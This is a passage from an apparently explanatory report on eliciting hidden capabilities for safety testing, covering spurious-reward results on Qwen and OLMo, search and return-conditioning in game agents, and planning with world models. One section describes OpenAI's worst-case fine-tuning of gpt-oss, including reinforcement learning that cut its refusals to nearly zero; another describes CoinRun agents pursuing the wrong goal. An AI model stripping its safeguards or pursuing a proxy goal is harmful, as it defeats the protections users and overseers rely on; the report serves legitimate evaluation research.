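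Some of the gain came from an unfair baseline. The prompt "Let's solve this using Python" raised the model's score by 15 points without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text scored 19.4 points higher than Qwen's default prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format substantially lowered the scores of the base versions of Qwen2.5, which had not been trained on chats. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score the model got without that format.

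In these cases, fine-tuning made up for a poor choice of prompt. A tester who knew that the model had not been trained on chats could have avoided the problem with no extra work. Without that knowledge, a tester could still have discovered the problem by training the model on coin tosses.

### What the random rewards brought out

The other dispute is over whether Qwen's improvement came from mathematical ability or from remembering the test. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and correctly answered 53.6% from the partial text. Llama 3.1's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. This is strong evidence that problems from MATH-500, and probably their solutions, were in Qwen's pretraining data.

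Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, which Qwen could not have seen. Training with correct rewards steadily improved its results. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems, which largely disappeared on the 10-step ones. Shao and colleagues had seen something similar on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions were written after the models' training data was collected. Rewards other than the correct one changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

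Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards helped Qwen recall memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by examining the model's internal layers. However, the paper counted questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. A real improvement in reasoning would produce the same pattern, so this evidence is weaker than the test with unfinished problems.

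Contamination does not explain everything. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards also helped Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle, where it almost never used code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data that was not among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. It also rejects the explanation based on GRPO's limits. According to Mao and colleagues, it argues instead that random rewards do less damage to an accurate model because it gives fewer wrong answers for them to reinforce.

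Mao and colleagues tested this last idea. OLMo's developers publish snapshots of the model from different points in its training, so the team could compare one from the end of pretraining with one from slightly later, after the developers had begun to add more task-focused data. They trained both on the same saved answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When trained on answers from the earlier snapshot, the earlier snapshot gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When trained on answers from the later snapshot, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively. Both were rewarded by luck for the same number of wrong answers, so the difference must have come from the models.

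The problems in these experiments were newly generated, so the model could not simply have recalled answers from a leaked test. Across twelve snapshots from the later stage of OLMo's training, the average change after training on random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points in only three. This inconsistency makes random rewards a poor tool for elicitation. A tester could repeat the training many times and keep the best result, but choosing that result requires knowing the correct answers.

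Memorised answers and an unsuitable starting prompt together seem to account for most of Qwen's gain on MATH-500. A result like this could easily mislead a safety tester. Fine-tuning would have revealed knowledge the model really had, but only of a particular set of test questions, which is little evidence of how well it would do on new problems.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

When fine-tuning uses correct answers, a higher score might mean that the training revealed an existing skill or taught a new one. The difference matters even when people can fine-tune the weights themselves, because almost all of them can draw out a skill that appears after one example, but not one that takes a month of expert training. If a skill appears only after a month of training, a developer also cannot conclude that the model was dangerous as released.

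Three tests help to tell these cases apart:

- **Number of examples.** If a handful of demonstrations produces a large gain, they probably did not contain the skill. One solved programming problem cannot teach a model to program, so Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models must already have known how.
- **Transfer.** The tester fine-tunes on one kind of problem and tests on another. A gain on problems that the training did not cover suggests an existing general skill, as when maths demonstrations unlocked coding.
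- **A less-trained model.** The tester gives the same fine-tuning to a system of the same design that has had less or no earlier training. If it reaches the same score, the fine-tuning could have taught the skill by itself.

None of these tests is decisive. A fine-tuned model may transfer a shortcut instead of a skill, and a deeply buried skill may take many examples to bring out. Together, the tests can still narrow the possibilities, and we can try them on Mao and colleagues' experiments on OLMo.

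At the end of pretraining, OLMo solved 2.5% of newly generated school-level word problems. After 500 steps of reinforcement learning with correct rewards, it solved between 61.5% and 90.5%, an average gain of 79.5 points. A tester who only prompted the pretrained model would have recorded almost no ability.

Mao and colleagues ran the same 500 steps of fine-tuning on an early pretraining snapshot of OLMo, which had been trained on 34 billion tokens instead of 3,896 billion. The snapshot gained 0.4 points. The fine-tuning could not have taught the skill from scratch, so the later model must have learned most of what it needed during pretraining.

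The amount of training is less clear evidence for the same conclusion. Five hundred steps are very few compared with trillions of tokens of pretraining, but far more than the single demonstration that was enough to reveal the ability of Greenblatt and colleagues' models. The gain also depended on the information in the rewards, since the same snapshot gained only 4.3 points on average with random rewards. It seems to have learned the parts of the skill in pretraining, then learned from the correct rewards to combine them reliably. Mao and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of problem, so their results don't show whether the improvement transfers to other kinds.

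"Revealed" and "taught" therefore both describe part of what happened. Testers learn more from how much training the ability took and how little the early snapshot gained from the same amount. This is why reachability is defined relative to a training budget. Reachability can also differ between systems that score the same on an ordinary test. Two OLMo snapshots both solved 3.5% of the problems before fine-tuning, but after the same training with correct rewards, the best run of one reached 8.5% and the best run of the other reached 55%.

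A tester needs an earlier version of the same system to make this comparison. OLMo's developers publish earlier versions, but most companies do not. For a new kind of system, a tester could instead train a randomly initialised copy, which requires the architecture but no earlier version. This comparison is weaker because almost any pretrained system would learn faster than a random one.

### Fine-tuning with the developer's own tools

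In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download and retrain, after making an unusually thorough attempt to elicit their abilities by fine-tuning them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, which is too little to build a comparable model from scratch.

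The researchers trained the larger model in two stages. They first used reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with requests it had been trained to refuse. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and its scores on general benchmarks held up. They then trained it further on biology tasks and, separately, on cybersecurity tasks, while it used the tools such work requires.

The results show why both stages mattered. On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model did better than human experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains in biology partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater ability, so the training both revealed existing ability and added to it. On other tests, including finding errors in laboratory procedures, the fine-tuned model still fell well short of experts despite training aimed at that weakness.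 Overall it did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" capability threshold. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached that level either.

Wallace and colleagues' results are good evidence of what skilled people could get from the model at that time, but not that fine-tuning works without knowledge of how a model was trained. They used the same reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, gave the model a browsing tool it had already learned to use, and ran it at its highest reasoning effort. They also knew that it had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, so they expected improvements in particular areas rather than a general jump.

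An outside team could download the same weights but would have to work out many of these choices for itself. Greenblatt and colleagues had trouble with a standard algorithm, which suggests that an outside team could lose some performance this way, although a capable one might recover most of it. The difference between the developer's tools and an outsider's would probably be larger for a system trained in an unfamiliar way, because there would be fewer public recipes to copy.

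The other methods that Wallace and colleagues tried added little. Taking the most common answer from many attempts did not improve the two biology scores they checked, and supervised fine-tuning and better harnesses did little to raise cybersecurity scores. A tester who had used only these methods would have recorded a lower score.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but did not give similar training to the other companies' open models they compared it with, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. They acknowledge that this understates the worst those models could do. gpt-oss may therefore have added even less to the risk from open models than the scores suggest, and the existing risk may have been higher than anyone had measured.

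## Eliciting ability from systems trained by reinforcement learning in simulation

Many capable AI systems have never processed any text. Engineers train them by trial and error in a simulator, a program that imitates a game, a machine or a place. At each step the simulator sends the agent an observation, such as the positions of the pieces on a board or the angles of a robot's joints. The agent's policy maps that observation to an action. The simulator then computes what happens next and whether the agent has earned a reward. The policy's weights start out random, so the agent's first actions are random too.

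A fast simulator can give an agent a great deal of practice. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent that learned an online strategy game by playing against itself, with a reward only for winning. The simulator runs at over 40 million frames per second on one graphics processor. After seven days of training on four processors, the agent finished first in all ten weekly rankings of a two-month trial against the public. It beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 games to 18.

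An agent like this takes only observations as input, so a tester cannot give it written instructions, and it never learned what words mean. Everything it can do comes from what it could observe, which actions it could take and what earned a reward during training.

Training an agent on a single activity removes some of the spurious failures that METR lists for language models, because the agent never refuses or stops to wait for approval. A Go program playing Go is always trying to win, in Harding and Sharadin's thin sense of trying. A tester's first score on the trained task may therefore be close to the best one, but it still depends on the conditions the tester chooses, including which copy of the weights to run. Straka and colleagues found that a running average of the weights from training consistently played better than the latest weights, so a tester who received only the latest weights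 would measure a weaker player.

### Search before each move

The best-documented way to raise a trained agent's score in games is to let it look ahead. The clearest measurement comes from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned from thousands of human games (Google DeepMind, 2017), whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random play and practised only against itself.

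Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a network that receives the positions of the stones and the recent history of the game. It outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The simplest way to play is to choose the most probable move every time. The alternative is Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats three steps many times before each move:

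1. The program follows a line of play from the current position. It favours moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves that the network considers likely but the search has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches a position it has not examined, the network evaluates that position.
3. The program updates the average value of every move along the line.

It then chooses a move according to how often the search tried each one.

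Silver and colleagues compared the two ways of playing on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The bare network had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion. With five seconds of search per move, the rating was 5,185. That was higher than any earlier version, including one that had beaten leading professionals 60 games to 0. On the usual Elo formula, a player who is *d* points behind wins a share of games equal to

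1 / (1 + 10<sup>*d*/400</sup>)

A gap of 2,130 points implies that the bare network would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. That figure is too extreme to take literally, but the gap is clearly very large.

The strength of KataGo, an open-source Go program, also depends on how much it searches. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), its network plays at the level of a weak professional without search, with a rating of about 2,738. With eight simulated lines of play per move it reaches about 3,063, which would put it among the top 500 players in the world. Beyond 128 lines per move it is superhuman, and at 512 its estimated rating is 4,500, over 600 points above the best human. A regulator whose threshold was "better than any human" would therefore get a different answer depending on the amount of search.

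Published scores sometimes come from tests without search. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) reports that its Go agent, QZero, reached the rank of 5 dan on an online platform after about five months of training. For simplicity, all the tests used the network without search. The rank is a sound measure of the network alone and a lower bound on what the same weights might do with search.

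In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. He used AlphaZero, which combines self-play with tree search. During training and in his standard tests, the search examined 64 positions per move. He then tested saved models on a 9-by-9 board with searches of 1 to 512 positions. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a model could reach the same strength with about 15 times less compute at test time.

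We can express this as a compute-equivalent gain, the measure Davidson and colleagues use. If 15 times more search is worth 10 times more training, then *k* times more search is worth *k*^0.85 times more training, because log 10 / log 15 is 0.85. Raising the search from 64 positions to 512 is worth about six times more training, and cutting it from 64 to 1 is like testing a model trained with 3% of the compute. The rule fails near random play and near perfect play, where more compute changes little, and Jones measured it only for Hex on a small board. Still, the gain from search is at least as large as many of the gains Davidson and colleagues collected for language models.

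Search also requires less knowledge of how a system was trained than most techniques for language models do. The tester needs access to the network's estimates and the rules of the game, which the program uses to work out the results of moves. Jones's results show that the amount of search does not have to match the amount used in training. In these games, a competent outsider with the weights could probably recover most of the hidden strength.

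Search becomes harder when players cannot see everything. In Stratego, a board game in which each side hides the identity of its 40 pieces, the value of a move depends on what the opponent's pieces are, and there are more than 10<sup>33</sup> possible arrangements. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) say that an earlier industrial project costing millions of dollars effectively did without search because it seemed too difficult.

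The Stratego program Ataraxos has a policy network and a second network that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, it samples possible arrangements from the second network, plays out each candidate move with its policy on both sides, and averages the estimated results. It then uses these averages to make one more reinforcement learning update to its policy, for the current decision only. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. It took about 1.26 seconds per move, and training cost a few thousand dollars. Longer searches with more samples made it stronger.

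Both parts of this search come from the policy's training. Sokota and colleagues trained the guessing network on games that the final policy played against itself, and the extra update uses the same two penalties that kept self-play stable. An outsider who had only the policy's weights would need to build a simulator, generate the games, train a guessing network and find a suitable update rule. An outsider who skipped this work would record the policy's score without search and might reasonably believe it was the best available.

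### Asking for a high score

Some policies take an extra input that states how well the agent should do. Their developers train them on recordings of past play, without letting them act in the simulator, and this method treats the recordings much as a language model treats text. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, write each recording as a sequence

R<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>, R<sub>2</sub>, s<sub>2</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>, …

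where *s* is the state of the game, *a* is the action the player took and *R* is the return, the total reward the player collected from that point until the end. The network learns to predict each action from what comes before it. At test time nobody knows the future return, so the tester states a target. After every step the software subtracts the reward just earned and feeds the remainder back in.

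Chen and colleagues give the example of finding a route through a network of points, where the agent loses one point for each step until it reaches the goal. The training data contain only random walks. Suppose three recorded walks from the same starting point took 3, 6 and 10 steps. The model learns to associate a return, or total score, of −3 with the moves of the short walk and −10 with the moves of the long one. If the tester asks for −3, the model takes the short route. If the tester asks for −10, it wanders. The weights are the same in both cases, and both outputs correctly answer the tester's request. Chen and colleagues describe the return as "acting as a prompt for generation".

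A network of the same kind, trained without the stated return, only imitated the recordings. On a scale where a professional gamer scores 100, the version with the return scored 268 on the Atari game Breakout and the imitator scored 139. On Pong the scores were 106 and 85. On two other games the difference was within the variation between runs.

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, extended the method to 41 Atari games with a single model of 200 million weights. The recordings came from agents at every stage of learning, so they contained beginners' play as well as experts'. Asking a person to choose a good target for each game would be awkward, so the model also predicts which returns are likely and samples one, with a bias towards high returns. It chooses a return R with log-probability proportional to

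log P(R) + κ × (R − R<sub>low</sub>) / (R<sub>high</sub> − R<sub>low</sub>)

P(R) is the model's estimate of how likely the return R is, and κ, set to 10, controls the strength of the bias. With this rule the model averaged 126% of human performance, while the recordings it learned from averaged 101%. It beat a model trained only to imitate in 31 of the 41 games.

The rule can also select too high a return. Lee and colleagues used the same range of returns, −20 to 100, for every game. Each extra point therefore adds 10/120 to the log-odds of choosing a return, so the bias multiplies the odds of choosing one return over another 50 points lower by about 65. If the model gives a return of 40 a probability of 50% and a return of 90 a probability of 0.1%, then after the bias it would choose 90 about once for every eight times it chose 40. If no recorded player of that game ever exceeded 50, the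 model would then be predicting actions from an input it had never received in training.

Tatematsu and Wachi (2025), in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, found that this happens. They used the published weights without further training and replaced the fixed bias with counts from the recordings. For each game, they calculated how often a given return belonged to an expert, and corrected the model's predictions where they differed from the data. Across 39 games, the overall score rose 28%, from 1.35 to 1.73, where 1 is the level of a human player. Scores rose by more than 10% on fourteen games and fell by more than 10% on four. The score on Krull rose from about 1.0 to 6.3, while the score on Frostbite fell from 0.50 to 0.19.

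These gains were improvements on a method whose designers already knew that the model expected a return as input. A tester who did not know what the return input was for, and left it at an arbitrary value, could get beginner-level play from a model that can also play at an expert level. Tatematsu and Wachi needed the training recordings to find a good value. Those recordings are public, but a company that trained a similar policy on private data would have to disclose at least the range of returns for each task.

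### Stating a goal or a reward

A behavioural foundation model is a policy trained to produce many kinds of behaviour, and the user selects one at test time. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) presents Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated human body. *OMG* (2026), a paper on controlling humanoid robots, describes Meta Motivo and a related system, BFM-Zero, as "promptable". Both can follow a recorded movement or reach a given posture without separate training for each one.

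The prompt is a list of numbers, *z*, which the policy receives along with its observations. Both systems use what researchers call forward-backward representations, which consist of two learned functions. The backward function B turns a state of the body into a list of numbers. The forward function F estimates, in the same terms, which states the policy will go on to visit if it takes action *a* in state *s* while following the code *z*. To request a task, the user writes a reward *r* that scores each state, such as how high the head is, and calculates

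*z* = the average of r(s) × B(s) over many sample states

Multiplying F by *z* estimates how much reward each action will lead to, and the policy favours actions with high estimates. To request a posture *g*, the user sets *z* to B(g), without adjusting the weights.

Eliciting behaviour with a reward is closer to prompting a language model than anything else in this group of systems, and it has similar pitfalls. Two rewards that look equally reasonable may produce different behaviour. A reward for a high head could produce standing or jumping, and the result also depends on which sample states the user averages over. Any detail of the reward that B does not capture is lost, so a poor result could mean that the policy lacks the skill or that the code failed to describe it. A tester can distinguish the two by eliciting the behaviour another way. If the policy can copy a recording of a handstand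 but fails when given a reward for one, it has the skill and the reward failed to elicit it.

The software around such a policy also matters. *OMG* says that these systems work close to the level of individual movements. Its own contribution is a layer that turns language, sound or human motion into reference movements that a robot can carry out. It also describes a system that rewrites commands so that the robot can recover from trouble. Layers like these partly act as a harness, and a tester who removed them might blame the policy for failing to execute commands.

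### Practice within an episode

Developers can also train an agent to learn while it acts. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes the Adaptive Agent, which DeepMind trained in XLand 2.0, a simulator that automatically generates three-dimensional worlds and games. The rules, layout and other players vary from task to task, and some tasks require experimenting or using tools. The agent gets a reward only when it meets the goal. It may attempt a task several times, and between attempts the simulator resets the world but not the agent's memory.

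The weights do not change during these attempts, but the memory carries information from earlier attempts into the next decision. Because training covered a vast range of tasks, remembering the answers to particular ones helped little, while finding out how a new world works in the first attempt helped in the later ones. Language models seem to have acquired in-context learning for a similar reason.

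An agent trained this way might spend its first attempt exploring and score badly, so that attempt may be the least informative one for a tester. A tester who ran each task once, or who cleared the agent's memory before every attempt because that is good practice for most software, would miss the ability that the training was designed to produce. GPT-6 Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3 in the harness that did not preserve its private reasoning may have had a similar cause.

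A tester could use the developer's records to decide how to test such an agent. They would show how many attempts it had per task in training, whether its memory survived between them, and whether the attempts counted equally towards the reward. Without the records, a tester could run many attempts with the memory intact and check whether scores rise. This takes little effort, but the tester first has to suspect that the agent can adapt.

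### Matching the simulator's interface

Every policy expects its observations in the format that its simulator used. A language model can often handle an unusual layout because web text contains many different ones, whereas training on a single layout gives a policy no incentive to learn others.

Testing Lee and colleagues' Atari model requires specific knowledge of how it was trained. Its input is the last four frames of a game, each encoded as 36 image patches followed by a return, an action and a reward, which makes 39 tokens per frame and 156 in total. Rewards can only be −1, 0 or +1, so a 50-point target and a 10-point target both count as 1. Returns are sums of these simplified rewards and are capped at 100. A tester who read that a good player scores 400 on some game and asked the model for a return of 400 would be requesting a number it has no token for.

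A robot trained in simulation may fail a test because its inputs differ from those it was trained on. Its policy may expect joint angles in a fixed order, in radians, 50 times a second. If the tester's software sends them in degrees, or half as often, the robot may fall over at once, and the failure will look like an inability to walk. Small errors, such as a delay of a few hundredths of a second that the simulator did not have, are harder to catch because they may only make the robot somewhat clumsier.

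An invented example shows how these conditions combine. A company trains a robot in simulated warehouses to fetch parcels during a 60-minute shift. It trains the policy on recordings from controllers of varying skill, and one input is the number of parcels the robot should deliver in the rest of the shift. The robot spends several shifts in each training warehouse, and its memory carries over between them. In a warehouse it has not seen before, the robot needs 15 minutes to find the shelves. After that, it fetches a parcel every 5 minutes when it imitates the slow controllers and every 2.5 minutes when it imitates the fast ones.

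An outside evaluator receives the weights and a short description of the inputs, and tests the robot in three ways:

| Set-up | Stated target | Memory of earlier shifts | Parcels delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example value from the instructions | 9 | None | 45 / 5 = 9 |
| Target near the top of the training range | 24 | None | 45 / 2.5 = 18 |
| Same target, second shift in the same warehouse | 24 | Kept | 60 / 2.5 = 24 |

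All three rows use the same weights. In the first, the robot delivers exactly the number of parcels requested, so the evaluator sees no reason to try again. The 24 parcels in the last row are still a lower bound on what the robot can deliver, since a planner that chose the robot's route might shorten each trip. A request for 200 parcels would have been outside the policy's training range, and the robot might have done worse than in the first row.

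### An agent that runs past the coin

A policy can also fail a test because it pursues something other than what the tester measures. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation when the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them towards the wrong goal. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In the ordinary version, the agent always starts at the far left of the level and the coin is always at the far right.

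*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents tended to run past it to the end of the level. In training, moving right and moving to the coin had earned the same reward. The paper distinguishes agents that die or get stuck, which lack capability, from agents that miss the coin but reach the end safely, which can navigate well but have learned the wrong goal.

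A tester who counts only coins would confuse the ability to find them with the ability to get through a level. *CoinRun* (2023) trained a standard agent on 100,000 generated levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, which might look like a moderate ability to find coins, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin visible behind it.

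The score of 59% therefore overstates the agent's ability to seek coins, since most of those it collected may have been on its route anyway. It also understates the agent's ability to cross a level full of hazards, which a count of coins does not measure. Harding and Sharadin's test for trying would detect the problem, because if the agent were trying to get the coin, moving the coin should change where it goes, and it mostly does not. A tester without that theory could also find the problem by recording where the agent ends up in each level.

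Knowing what never varied in training helps greatly with elicitation. Anyone told that the coin in CoinRun was always on the right would think of moving it. A more complicated simulator could have thousands of such regularities, and an outsider would have to guess which ones the agent had come to rely on. Developers can remove some of these regularities in advance. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the CoinRun result, then trained an agent with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, which was enough for it to find coins anywhere in the level.

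It is less clear whether the original agents have any hidden ability to collect coins. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that even agents trained only with the coin on the right picked it up more often than an agent that ignored it completely would. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, examined an agent trained on CoinRun and concluded that its internal state does not seem to represent the coin at all. If they are right, changing the test conditions could not bring out coin-seeking, and further training would have to teach the agent to notice coins. That training would be much shorter than training from random weights, because the agent can already dodge enemies and cross the level.

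## Eliciting ability from world models and other systems that predict but do not act

A policy trained in simulation chooses actions. A world model, the kind of system that some researchers expect to succeed language models, predicts what an action would lead to. It takes the current state of a situation and a proposed action, and outputs the next state:

next state = f(current state, action)

The state in a world model can be an image, a list of positions or a compressed description that the model learned. The model can predict several steps ahead for a sequence of actions by feeding each prediction back in as input.

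On its own, a world model has no goal. Given a box on a table and a push to the left, it predicts that the box will end up further left, whether or not anyone wants it there. To get the box to a mark on the table, an engineer has to add two parts. A cost function gives each predicted outcome a number, which is lower the closer the outcome is to the goal. A planner then looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost:

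best sequence = the actions a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>T</sub> that minimise cost(predicted state after a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>T</sub>; goal)

Suppose the planner tries three sequences, and the model predicts that they will leave the box 12, 3 and 7 cm from the mark. The planner picks the second. If someone moves the mark, the planner makes a different choice using the same model weights. As with the robot that catches balls, the ability belongs to the whole combination, so a tester measuring it has to build most of the system.

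### The planning budget

The simplest planner tries random sequences and keeps the one with the lowest predicted cost. Suppose that one random sequence in 1,000 succeeds, and that the model always gives a successful sequence a lower cost than a failed one. The planner then succeeds whenever at least one of its *N* sequences is a good one, which happens with probability

1 − 0.999<sup>N</sup>

The planner succeeds about 9.5% of the time with 100 sequences and about 99.3% with 5,000, using the same model weights. An evaluator who stopped at 100 would report that the system usually fails, although the model is good enough for the planner to succeed almost every time.

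The assumption that the model gives good sequences the lowest cost matters a great deal. Suppose instead that for every good sequence there is a failing one that the model overrates, giving it a lower cost than any good sequence. The planner then succeeds only if it tries a good sequence and no overrated one.

| Sequences tried | Model always recognises success | Model overrates one failure in 1,000 |
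|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| 700 | 50.4% | 25.0% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

In the last column, the score rises with more search at first and then falls, because a long search almost always finds a failing sequence that is rated too highly. The score peaks at about 700 sequences, which an evaluator could find only by trying several budgets. An evaluator who assumed that more search is always better would choose 5,000 sequences and see almost no ability.

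### V-JEPA 2

Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) combines these parts on a real robot. The researchers first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. The network learned to predict a compressed description of hidden patches of each video, rather than each hidden pixel. This stage used no action data, because internet video does not record what commands anyone gave.

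They then froze that network and trained a second one, with 300 million weights, to predict how the description changes when a robot arm moves. They trained it on less than 62 hours of video of a table-top arm. Each action was a list of seven numbers for the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening. They used no information about which task the arm was doing or whether it succeeded.

The user states a goal by supplying an image of the desired result. The cost is the distance between the model's description of the predicted outcome and its description of the goal image. The planner uses the cross-entropy method, which improves on random guessing by repeating three steps:

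1. It samples a batch of action sequences around a current best guess.
2. The model predicts the outcome of each, and the planner keeps the few with the lowest cost.
3. It moves its guess to the average of those few and narrows the range it samples from.

After ten rounds of 800 samples, which took 16 seconds, the robot carried out one action, took a new picture and planned again.

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy that maps images directly to actions, which they had fine-tuned on the same robot recordings. The table gives the success rate as a percentage, averaged over ten trials in each laboratory.

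| Task | V-JEPA 2 with planner | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
| Move while holding a cup | 75 | 15 |
| Move while holding a box | 75 | 70 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up and place a box | 65 | 10 |

The system picked up and placed the box in 65% of trials, which presumably requires grasping it, yet it scored only 25% on the test of grasping alone. The set-ups or the criteria for success may have differed, and with twenty trials, chance could also explain some of the gap. But anyone who ran only the grasping test would have underestimated what the system could do with a box.

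The pick-and-place result also depended on intermediate goal images. The planner received three images in turn, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place, and worked towards them for 4, 10 and 4 steps respectively. Assran and colleagues say that without the intermediate images, this kind of task needs planning over a long horizon, where prediction errors build up and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length.

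The researchers based other conditions on what they knew about the training. They limited each action to about 13 cm of movement because larger movements were rare in the robot data. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. The model has to infer from the picture which way "left" is for the arm, and the arm's base is often out of view. An evaluator who tried only one sensible-looking camera position could record a lower score and have no reason to suspect the camera.

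Planning time also affected a comparison with Cosmos, a world model that generates video. Assran and colleagues adapted it to the same robot data and gave it 80 samples per round instead of 800, but it still needed 4 minutes for each action. With 800 samples, an 18-step task would have taken about 12 hours. Cosmos reached a target position in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task. The comparison is fair for someone who wants a usable robot today, but it doesn't show what Cosmos could do with more planning time. Assran and colleagues believed nobody had reported controlling a robot with Cosmos models before, so they had no established method to follow.

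### Telling a weak search from a weak model

Experiments with smaller world models have measured how much the size of the search matters. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested two published models, JEPA-WM and DINO-WM, without changing their weights. In one test, a simulation called Push-T, the system pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. A single plan from JEPA-WM succeeded in 12.5% of 144 episodes with a search of 320 sequences, and in 67.4% with the 9,000 sequences that the model's developers had used. On a navigation task called Wall, the same change raised success from 27.1% to 73.6%.

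Planning again after each action also raised scores. On PointMaze, where the system steers a ball through a maze, it raised the score with the large search from 77.1% to 91.0%. On Wall, it doubled the score with a small search. A tester who made one plan and followed it to the end could therefore miss much of the ability, even with the developers' search budget.

More search does not always help. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) reports that one model on Push-T had a 96% success rate with both 2,400 and 9,000 sequences. It concludes that the right search budget depends on both the model and the task. An evaluator could raise the budget until the score stops improving, but the score could level off because the system has reached its limit, because the planner is searching in the wrong places, or because the model ranks bad sequences above good ones.

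Zhang and Li found that the models often rank candidates badly. They executed the planner's candidate sequences in the simulator and compared the real outcomes with the predicted costs. With the small search on PointMaze, the final 64 candidates included a successful one in 90.3% of episodes, but the lowest-cost candidate succeeded in only 56.2%. In the large search, the model's costs guided the planner to a good region, but most of the remaining candidates were similar, so the lowest-cost one did no better than one picked at random from the final round.

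In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a test that separates the two kinds of failure. They run the planner on a task with a known solution, and when it fails, they use the model to compute the predicted cost of that solution. If that cost is lower than the cost of everything the planner tried, the planner would have chosen the solution if it had tried it, and they call this a search failure. If the model gives a failed sequence an equal or lower cost, they call it a scoring failure.

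On Push-T, 17 of 20 failures with DINO-WM were search failures. On recordings the models had not trained on, search failures made up 29 of 34 failures for DINO-WM and 23 of 28 for JEPA-WM. The opposite happened on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, where the known solution never had a lower cost than the planner's own candidates.

The cost function was not to blame on Metaworld. When Jia and colleagues applied it to the images the simulator really reached, it ranked a successful outcome above a failed one 94% of the time. When they applied it to the model's predictions of those images, the figure was 54%, close to guessing. They explain this with a simple decomposition:

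predicted cost = real cost + prediction error

A planner that picks the sequence with the lowest predicted cost out of many tends to pick one whose cost the model underestimated. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the candidates' true costs are similar, the model underestimates the chosen sequence's cost by about σ√(2 ln *N*) for *N* candidates. That is 3.0σ for 100 candidates and 4.3σ for 9,000. This matters little when the errors are small, but large errors make the search find the model's mistakes. The last column of the invented example shows this effect.

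The two kinds of failure call for different elicitation methods. On Push-T, Jia and colleagues added movements from recorded demonstrations to the planner's final candidates and let the model choose. This raised DINO-WM's successes from 62 to 78 out of 96 episodes, and JEPA-WM's from 68 to 82. On Metaworld, the best method was to average 30 recorded movements with similar start and end positions, which solved 127 of 168 tasks. Letting the model choose among the recorded movements solved at most 87. The averaging method doesn't use the world model, so its higher score is a good result for a robot but isn't evidence about the model.

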